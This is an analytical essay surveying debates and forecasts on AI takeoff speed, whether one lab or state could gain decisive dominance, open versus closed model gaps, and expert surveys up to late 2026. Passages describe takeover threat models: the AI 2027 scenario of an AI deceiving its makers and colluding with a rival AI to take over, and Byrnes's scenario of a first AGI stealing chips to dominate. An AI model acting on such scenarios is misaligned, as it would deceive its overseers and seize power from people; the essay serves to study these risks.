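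Hanson also thought that first movers had gained less from each great change in history than from the one before. The earliest form of life left no trace of any competitor, and humans displaced their closest relatives almost completely. When farming spread, the first farmers took over about half the territory, while their neighbours copied and intermarried with them. The regions that industrialised first gained an advantage, but they needed to trade with other places, which could copy them. Hanson attributed the decline mainly to information becoming much harder to keep secret.

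Yudkowsky replied that the deciding factor was how quickly a project's results fed back into the project. He thought this explained why human brains had taken over the world and Engelbart had not. In a 2011 debate he compared AI projects to species, whose members share genes only with each other, because each project tended to write its own code and use little of what other projects' systems had learned.

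Hanson thought the disagreement came down to whether AI improves mainly through *architecture*, the most important features of a system's design, or *content*, its many small, replaceable parts, including what it knows. If content matters more, the whole industry can grow very quickly without one project getting far ahead, but if architecture does, a team could find a powerful idea and keep it to itself. Twenty such ideas, each doubling the system's power, would multiply it about a million times, but Hanson thought taking over the world would require some sixty doublings. Yudkowsky expected that, after a critical point, the AI would need to improve another hundredfold to millionfold to develop nanotechnology, which would give it the remaining power it needed to take over.

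Large language models provide some evidence for both of them. The models need a vast amount of content, as Hanson expected. But companies didn't have to trade with thousands of specialists for it, because they could copy much of what people had written and train one model on it. This weakens Hanson's argument that no small team can hold most of the useful knowledge. The evidence on architecture favours him. The leading companies all build on the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017, and none has kept a decisive idea to itself for long.

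The leaders also started with more resources than the scenario assumed. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) quotes Hanson's later description of the scenario, in which one AI and a small team begin with resources that are tiny on a global scale. The leading companies in 2026 spend billions of dollars a year, so they would need to grow by a much smaller multiple to become dominant, but they are also much easier to notice.

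James Evans, Benjamin Bratton and Blaise Agüera y Arcas questioned the idea of a single mind in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, an article in *Science* in March 2026. They see intelligence as plural and social, and expect the next explosion to come from many people and AIs working together. This fits how AI companies already use their models, with thousands of copies dividing the work and checking one another. But plural intelligence can still have a single owner. Even if a million AI researchers specialise and argue with each other as people do in a university, a company that runs them all in its data centres controls what they work on.

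### What narrows a lead and what widens it

Followers have an advantage because they know what is possible. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024 without explaining how to build one. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model with a similar ability, and published its method. But R1 didn't match OpenAI's product. Cloutier and colleagues say nobody used R1 for economically valuable work.

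A follower can also train its model on a stronger model's answers, a technique called *distillation*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* mentions it as one way Chinese companies and makers of open models might compete with the leaders. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, so its maker gives every competitor a new starting point.

Employees take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, and five years later the two companies were competing for first place.

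Theft can be faster than any of these. A model's weights are a set of files, and a thief who copies them gets the result of months of training. Soviet spies inside the Manhattan Project helped to end the American atomic monopoly, but the Soviet Union still had to build factories, whereas a stolen model works as soon as it is on suitable chips. However, a stolen model goes out of date quickly. If AI progress ran at ten times today's pace, a thief who couldn't improve the model would be 39 times behind after four months.

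Factors that widen a lead matter more as research speeds up. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a project to map disagreements about AI risk, cites secrecy as one such factor. A company will tend to keep an invention to itself if it gains more by using it than by selling it, and self-improvement makes using it more valuable. If a company doesn't release its best model, rivals can't distil it or learn from how it behaves.

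Chips can also widen a lead. A company whose AI earns more can buy more hardware, which lets it run more AI and earn still more. High fixed costs keep new competitors out, and a leader might buy its weaker rivals or put them out of business. The post also predicts that a fast takeoff would speed up AI development more than the rest of society, leaving rivals and governments less time to react. But it notes that an intelligence explosion could speed up all the projects equally, in which case none would pull ahead.

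A company that keeps its best model secret gives up income it could have used to buy chips. While it depends on customers and investors, it has to show them something close to its best work. It could stop once its own research is worth more to it than the sales, and competition would then be less likely to keep power spread out.

### How large the leads are now

The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranks AI models on its Intelligence Index, which combines many tests. On 28 October 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place, nine points above Google's previous model, the firm reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026). By 18 November, three weeks later, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, according to its *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (November 2026).

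If rivals are only three weeks behind, the leader's AI would be less than twice as efficient as theirs, even if progress is ten times faster. If everyone else were that close, a company with a tenth of the world's chips would have about a fifth as much AI labour as the owners of the other chips combined. Such a race would end with several superintelligences, or with a winner whose advantage came from something other than a head start.

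The gap to models that anyone can download is larger. Epoch AI reported in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the best open-weight models had been about four months behind the best closed ones on its capabilities index since January 2026. The gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, and had widened slightly since October 2025. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, puts the lag on the same index at roughly three to seven months since R1.

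These figures depend on how people define the gap. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) used Artificial Analysis's index to measure how long each open model lagged behind the first closed model to reach the same level. In June, the Chinese open model GLM-5.2 scored 51, the same as GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. But the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, already scored 60, and nobody could yet say how much later an open model would reach that score.

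Public tests may make open models look better than they are, because developers can prepare for them. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on public and private tests and concluded that the public ones underestimate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months, or about a 1,500-fold difference in efficiency at ten times today's pace. The post adds that private tests might exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside companies, whose software sometimes has faults that lower the scores.

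Interconnects points out that standard tests give each model simple tools and a fixed budget, while customers use models in software their makers train them for, such as Claude Code. By August, Cloutier and colleagues thought the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks that had made Anthropic so much money.

Public rankings are weaker evidence about the leading companies because they leave out unreleased models, such as those whose scores METR saw at Anthropic. They also don't measure how many chips a company has. If two companies had equal scores but one could run ten times as many copies of its model, that company would be much more powerful.

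The public evidence strongly suggests that no company has a decisive lead in released models yet. It is weaker evidence about the future, because a company about to pull far ahead would have good reason not to release the model that let it do so.

### When states are the rivals

Chan and colleagues warn that a state could use an intelligence explosion to turn a modest lead in military research or operations into a decisive one, for example in cyberspace. A rival that expected this might threaten or attack that state first.

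In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang develop this into a theory of deterrence they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that seems about to gain control of superintelligence should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. Those rivals might start with covert cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, bomb its data centres. If every state knows this, none has much to gain from racing for sole control.

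Hanson and Yudkowsky discussed a similar idea in 2008. Hanson said that most people who thought a plan to build a world-dominating AI could succeed would treat it as an act of war, however kind the AI was meant to be. When Yudkowsky said that his argument would still hold for an intelligence explosion lasting two years, Hanson replied that if others could see the AI after one year, they would have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky thought keeping a project secure for two years would be difficult but "hardly unheard-of".

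Deterrence by sabotage requires rivals to notice the danger in time, and self-improvement makes that harder. New data centres are easy to see from space, but a software-driven intelligence explosion could happen inside existing ones. If a government takes four months to detect it, agree on a response and act, a leader progressing ten times as fast as today will have become 39 times as efficient by then. Governments would have to act on early, uncertain signs, so they could attack a project that was nowhere near dominance.

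*AI 2027* imagines such a race in detail. Its leading American company automates its own research, with a Chinese competitor a few months behind. China steals one of the company's models but has far fewer chips to improve it with. When the American AI shows signs of deceiving its makers, they have a strong reason to carry on anyway, because they fear losing the race. In the ending where they carry on, neither country wins, because the American and Chinese AIs make a deal and take over together.

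In the fictional scenario, the American AI is well ahead but still prefers a deal to a fight. A weaker side can deter a stronger one, even if it can't win, by being able to do enough damage that beating it isn't worthwhile. This is how a country with a few nuclear weapons can deter one with thousands. To achieve sole dominance, a leader therefore has to be far ahead and also able to disarm its rivals safely.

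Dominance could also come from inside a country. Chan and colleagues suggest that people with secret access to the best AI could use it to influence key decision-makers. Later, a government that had automated its main functions would need fewer people's cooperation to seize or keep power. A company or faction could gain control of one state this way without first being stronger than all the others.

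According to the same paper, power could stay balanced because AI may become superhuman at mathematics or hacking long before it is superhuman at everything, which would give others time to respond. The balance could even become more stable if AI spreads quickly or helps defenders more than attackers.

### Three kinds of first AGI

If the first AGI can't improve AI at all, research continues at roughly its present speed, and a four-month lead still makes the leader's AI about 1.4 times as efficient as a rival's. The leader can gain more by buying chips. With five times as many as a rival, it would have about seven times as much AI labour. It could put all that labour into making money or weapons, but its rivals would have months to copy the software and governments would have time to step in. Kokotajlo's estimate of at least 30 percent for a decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff seems high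 for this case, especially since *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* withdrew part of the reasoning behind it.

If self-improvement works but takes vast amounts of computing, only a few companies and states can take part. A head start can grow into a very large advantage over everyone else, because they can't speed up even if they have the leader's software. Within the group, an intelligence explosion would probably produce two or three powerful AIs if a rival were three weeks behind, but could produce only one if the nearest rival were eight months behind or short of chips. The need for huge data centres also gives governments something to inspect, seize or attack. This case is the closest to the AI industry of 2026, and it is where decisions about chips and secrecy matter most.

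Byrnes thinks a decisive strategic advantage "seems hard to avoid" because he expects the first superintelligence to appear suddenly, in a world with nothing like it. He thinks this even though a cheap brain-like AGI would seem to favour many winners. *Foom & Doom 1* expects that tens of thousands of groups around the world could train a superintelligence once the method is known.

Byrnes draws on Yudkowsky and Christiano's idea of *free energy*, meaning opportunities to gain power that nobody has yet used. Examples include profitable trades nobody has made and chips nobody has hacked or secured. Christiano hoped that well-behaved AIs would gradually use up these opportunities, leaving little for a hostile one. Byrnes replies that how much is left depends on the AI's ability. After five years of mediocre AGIs, there might be nothing left that a mediocre AGI could exploit, but a superintelligence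 would still find plenty. He argues that even if AI reached superintelligence in three or five steps, at least one step would be large enough for whoever took it first to crush everything that came before.

A large number of possible competitors may therefore not help, because the length of the lead depends on how soon the second one arrives. If the method stays secret for a year, it makes no difference that 10,000 other groups could have used it. If it leaks at once, rivals could be only about three weeks behind, based on Byrnes's guess about how much computing the training takes. A team with ten chips would also start with only about ten AGIs at human speed, so to dominate anyone it would have to rent, buy or steal far more chips in those three weeks.

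Byrnes expects that the first AGI could turn its lead into sole dominance by stealing chips. He compares this to a zombie film, in which every new zombie helps to make more, because each chip the AI steals makes it better at stealing others. Whether this would work depends on how well people have protected their chips by then, possibly with help from other AIs. The scenario is most convincing if the first AGI is far better at breaking into computers than anything defending them, and much less convincing if language models have already found and fixed most of the weaknesses.

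Byrnes thinks making everyone publish their methods wouldn't solve the problem, because it would make takeoff even faster and nobody could enforce it on a small group with a few chips. A secretive group with a long lead could spend some of it on safety tests, but he expects this to slow takeoff by months at best. Sabotage would hardly work either, because a government can watch a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city but not every room that might contain ten chips.

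## What researchers and forecasters expect

AI researchers in general don't share a prevailing expectation that the first AGI will improve itself and outrun every rival. Many think AI could greatly speed up AI progress, but fewer expect superintelligence soon after human-level AI. The main surveys didn't include a question about whether one project would outrun all the others. People at AI companies and people who work on AI safety more often expect a fast takeoff, but most of them don't expect it to begin with a small team surprising the world.

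### Whether AI would speed up progress

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, AI Impacts asked researchers who had published machine-learning papers how likely the argument for an intelligence explosion was to be broadly correct. The argument supposes that AI systems do nearly all research and development, so better AI speeds up technological progress, including progress in AI. According to the argument, technology would advance more than ten times as fast as before within five years of human-level AI. Respondents chose one of five probability ranges, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the median answer was 41 to 60 percent in all three surveys. Of the thousands who took part in 2023, 299 answered this question.

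The median hides a wide spread of opinion. These are the 2016 answers, from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017):

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% |
| 61–80% | 17% |
| 41–60% | 21% |
| 21–40% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% |

Half of these people gave the argument a 40 percent chance or less of being right, so the median was near the bottom of the middle range. Opinion could have become considerably more favourable by 2023 without changing the median answer. AI Impacts concluded that the typical participant didn't expect a rapid acceleration but thought it a serious possibility.

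The question was about technology in general, so someone who expects AI to improve ten times as fast while drug trials and factories hold back everything else should have given a low answer. The 2023 figures are also out of date, since AI still wrote only a few percent of Anthropic's approved code at the start of 2025.

In a pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR (2025) asked 18 people to estimate the chance that AI progress would triple in speed before 2029. This would require effective compute to grow as much in some two-year period as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Eight of the participants were experts with experience in AI research or AI forecasting, and their median estimate was 20 percent. The other 10 were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions, and their median was 8 percent.

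METR then asked them to suppose that AI did better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The superforecasters' median rose to 18 percent, while the experts' hardly changed, at 20.5 percent. Both groups still thought a tripling before 2029 unlikely. They differed more when METR asked them to suppose that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The experts in the study then thought a tripling more likely than not, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

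The median comes from only eight people, so one more participant could have moved it a lot. The forecasts also predate METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. That finding is evidence for acceleration, but it concerns one company's test scores and falls short of a tripling.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth.

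People already interested in the subject were more likely to end up in this sample. The interviewers invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven took part. They found seven of the participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, and another ten through recommendations and contacts from a training programme in AI safety.

Most of the researchers at leading AI companies saw a fairly clear path to automating AI research through steady improvement, while academics more often thought automating it would take new ideas. One PhD student doubted that language models could produce the rare idea that changes a field, partly because even experts can't recognise such an idea in advance.

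The researchers offered several explanations for this divide. People inside the companies had seen earlier objections fail one after another. Believers also tend to leave universities for the companies, which gain from making large promises to investors. Universities have a culture of scepticism, and one participant said that academics who talk about an intelligence explosion can be dismissed as "a bit of a crackpot". Company researchers may therefore know more about the technology but also have a stronger incentive to believe in an intelligence explosion, while academics may doubt it more in public than in private.

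The divide may also be partly geographical. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there thought an intelligence explosion was impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies cared mostly about useful products. Participants described similar scepticism in Germany and Britain. A few impressions can't establish what a country's researchers think, but they are a reason not to assume that opinion in San Francisco represents the whole field.

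### How soon superintelligence would follow

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked about speed more directly in 2012 and 2013. They asked respondents to assume that human-level machine intelligence would exist, and to estimate how likely machines were to greatly surpass every human in most professions within 2 years of its arrival, and within 30. The median answers were 10 percent for 2 years and 75 percent for 30. A hard takeoff would take much less than two years, so anyone who answered 10 percent for two years should have given a hard takeoff at most 10 percent.

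This sample probably leaned towards believers. According to *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had organised, and one survey had a response rate of only 31 percent. A hard takeoff was therefore a minority view even in a group likely to be open to it. Müller and Bostrom didn't put much trust in such forecasts either. In *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (posted online in 2025), they note that predictions about AI are often inaccurate, and that people tend to expect human-level AI about 25 years from whenever they are asked.

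AI Impacts found a similar pattern when it surveyed machine-learning researchers, who mostly expected human-level AI to have large effects eventually and saw a smaller chance of them arriving almost at once. In 2016, the median respondent gave a 20 percent chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of human-level AI, and an 80 percent chance within 30. Answers changed very little in later surveys.

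*Predictions of AGI Takeoff Speed vs. Years Worked in Commercial Software*, a 2014 chart by Brian Tomasik, an essayist on the long-term future, was an early attempt to compare individual views. It places well-known people according to the takeoff they expected and how long they had worked on commercial software. Tomasik made it in a few hours from what he already knew, and warned readers not to trust it much. Some placements were guesses. For instance, he counted Elon Musk as expecting a hard takeoff because Musk thought human-level AI was near and was very worried about what would follow.

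Tomasik also described two camps. People around MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, mostly in their twenties and thirties, were most impressed by elegant mathematics and gave hard takeoff a relatively high probability. Members of transhumanist organisations such as Humanity+ tended to be older, were more impressed by messy, complex systems, and leaned towards a soft takeoff. Each camp often thought the other badly misunderstood AGI.

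Tomasik compared his chart with the Müller and Bostrom survey using the survey's average answer for two years, 19 percent, and its standard deviation of 24 points. A bell curve with those values would put about 16 percent of answers above 43 percent, but it would also put about a fifth below zero, so the answers can't have followed one, as Tomasik suspected. The figures still show that respondents disagreed a lot, and a few must have given answers far above the median.

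### One winner or several

Neither AI Impacts, nor Müller and Bostrom, nor METR in its pilot study asked how likely it was that the first project to reach AGI would overpower all the others. We can't infer the answer from forecasts of acceleration, because someone who gives an intelligence explosion a 90 percent chance could still expect three or four companies to go through it together.

The interviews come closest to showing whether researchers expect the first AGI to outrun its rivals. Six of the 25 participants raised the concentration of power as a concern, and one former company researcher feared that the first developer to automate AI research would gain permanent control over the future of AI. But participants were answering a general question about risks. People can worry about an outcome without expecting it, and the other 19 may have been thinking about other risks.

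Field and colleagues asked whether companies would release models able to speed up AI research. Of the 20 people who answered clearly, ten expected companies to keep such models to themselves, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, some because they thought it would vary by company. Secrecy would help a leader stay ahead, but three participants doubted that companies could keep an advantage for long, because employees leave, spies steal secrets and rivals make the same discoveries. Seven thought that governments might step in, and one expected the FBI to raid the company.

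Even people who expect a very fast takeoff don't necessarily expect one ruler. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, if the scenario's AI does what its makers want, power would by default pass to between ten and a hundred American technology leaders and government officials, who would be too divided to form a true dictatorship. Evans and colleagues go further, calling the idea of a single mind improving itself "almost certainly wrong in its most fundamental assumption". All three authors are connected with a Google research team, so this doubt also exists inside a leading AI company.

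### The September 2026 warning

The intelligence explosion became a much more mainstream subject in September 2026, when Chan and colleagues published their paper. Its 22 authors include Hinton, Bengio and people from OpenAI and Anthropic, as well as Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Others work at Oxford, Cambridge, Berkeley and Toronto, or at policy institutes.

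Some researchers consider an intelligence explosion possible, and expect AI to automate most, and possibly all, AI research within a few years. Some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to complete research projects that last months. These researchers want governments to treat preparation as urgent, for instance by developing ways to pause particular research workloads and rehearsing an intelligence explosion in war games.

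The paper gives no probability that any of this will happen. Authors who put the chance of an intelligence explosion at 10 percent and at 80 percent could both sign it, because either number would justify preparing. The paper also doesn't predict a single winner, although it warns that existing checks on power could fail.

The list of authors also isn't a representative sample of expert opinion, because people who think the whole idea is confused wouldn't have joined. Those from AI companies know things that outsiders don't, but their employers benefit when people believe their products are about to become enormously powerful. Those employers might also prefer to avoid the regulation that the paper calls for. The list does show that the idea is no longer confined to a few institutes and internet forums, as it largely was in 2014.

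News coverage sometimes left out the paper's caution. Olson (2026) wrote near the top of the Axios article *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that, according to the authors, AI able to automate its own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion, but the authors had written "could". Further down, Olson explained that they considered it far from certain and listed the obstacles they had described, such as a lack of computing power and the length of training runs.

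In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. They could want this without expecting a fast takeoff, because they worry about cyberattacks or unemployment, or because a 5 percent chance of disaster seems too high to them.

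Part of the public disagreement comes from different uses of the term "recursive self-improvement." The Associated Press, in Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026), reported that some AI companies use it for any help that AI gives in improving models, while others reserve it for AI that does so fully autonomously. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that developers have for years used older models to write code for newer ones. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, agreed that AI was already doing part of the work but expected the process to speed up as AI did more of it. Both could answer yes to a survey asking whether recursive self-improvement is happening, but only Aguirre would mean that a takeoff was close.

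In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence. One of their reasons for caution is a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

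They could be right about society even if progress inside the AI companies accelerates sharply. A hospital that needs five years to change its procedures won't do it in five weeks just because a better model has come out. Slow adoption is a weaker argument against a hard takeoff, since a superintelligence that acted on its own wouldn't have to wait for institutions to change. Chan and colleagues partly agree, saying that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technology much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time.

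METR's pilot study found the same disagreement among its forecasters, who estimated the probability of four extreme events, including the world's energy use doubling or halving in one year. For each event, the superforecasters' median was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. The gap remained when both groups assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast. The experts generally took a tripling to mean that AGI had arrived, and expected AGI to change the world quickly. Many superforecasters thought physical limits and human intervention would prevent such rapid change.

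### Two descriptions of the same people

Byrnes and the economics blogger Noah Smith seem to disagree about what people in AI believe. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes guessed that probably more than 95 percent of people working on AI safety and governance think language models are on a smooth, continuous path to superintelligence. He wrote that most safety researchers consider the old foom scenario somewhere between "extraordinarily unlikely" and "already falsified". But Smith, in his September 2026 introduction to an article by Naam, described belief in a "fast takeoff" or "FOOM" as widespread among AI researchers, entrepreneurs and people in AI safety.

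Byrnes and Smith can both be right because they mean different things by "foom". Byrnes means that a small team with very few chips suddenly produces a superintelligence. Smith means that AI gets better and better at improving itself until its abilities take off. A safety researcher who expects OpenAI or Anthropic to automate its research with a million copies of a language model, and to have a superintelligence eight months later, would reject Byrnes's scenario and accept Smith's. Her forecast is also smooth, in the sense that each model is only somewhat better than the last.

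Among people who worry about AI, most of those who expected a small, secret project to build the first AGI seem to have dropped that view since 2014, because the leading AI systems turned out to need enormous data centres and the public has used them for years. Some still expect a takeoff within months, but they now seem to expect it to happen at one of the largest companies.

Neither description comes from a survey, and Smith's group is wider than Byrnes's. Byrnes says that many people he counts among the 95 percent will agree, when asked directly, that a new kind of AI might replace language models, but then answer every other question as if it won't. A survey could therefore find that most of them think his view is possible, even though hardly any plan for it.

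Smith calls himself agnostic about an intelligence explosion and doubts that the question matters much in practice. He expects AI in 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not progress explodes in 2027. Reaching that point without an explosion would be a gradual takeoff by the usual definition.

### Forecasts after METR's assessment

Forecasts from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, have moved later. Before the scenario came out in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion had already changed from 2027 to 2028. That December, the group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group now expected AI to help less before that point.

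The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for the full automation of coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defined this as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the estimates had become only slightly shorter by August.

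METR's assessment of Anthropic changed these forecasts much more. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* on 10 November that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slowed progress. At that point, a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human team working without AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who expected this soonest of the group, had given it only a 50 percent chance of happening before 2029. They calculated that, if METR is right, the acceleration due to AI is five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027*.

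A forecast that moves this much in three months depends heavily on the latest evidence, and most of this evidence came from a single company. METR itself wouldn't have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3. Still, the forecasting group has moved its dates in both directions, so it is less likely to be reading every new result as confirmation.

Most of these revisions concern when AI will automate research, which is a separate question from how long it would then take to reach superintelligence. *AI 2027* described a takeoff of about a year from the full automation of coding to superintelligence. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress had run at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, the takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. That is too long to count as a hard takeoff under the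 strict definition, but it would still give governments very little time to write a law.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the new forecasts but worried that some people now treated superintelligence in 2027 as the normal expectation. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year below 50 percent, though not far below. He would be surprised not to see something close to one by the end of 2028 if nobody slowed AI down. He had made most of his own revision before METR's assessment, because Anthropic and OpenAI had been describing rapid progress for months.

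Greenblatt had predicted that AI would speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. Both follow the subject closely and weren't committed to a fast takeoff, so their surprise is better evidence than another confident forecast from someone who had expected the acceleration.

Mowshowitz's list of updates includes Dwarkesh Patel's forecast of superintelligence by 2030, which leaves room for a takeoff of several years. Christiano's new position is more striking because he made the best-known case for gradual change. Mowshowitz reports that Christiano now predicts very rapid progress very soon, thinks AIs could take over within 6 to 12 months, and wants a pause until alignment and security are much better.

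Useful AI did come first, as Christiano expected, so he may not have given up his old argument. But he counts a takeoff as gradual only if world output doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year, and the world economy is still growing far too slowly for that. If AIs took over in 2027 and then doubled the economy within a year, the takeoff would be fast by his definition.

The forecasters who attract attention are also a selected group. Most chose to study takeoff because they thought it could matter enormously. A forecast that moved by two years after METR's assessment got a headline, while someone who read the assessment and kept their forecast had little reason to write about it. Asking the same people the same questions every few months, and including people with no special interest in takeoff, would avoid most of this problem.
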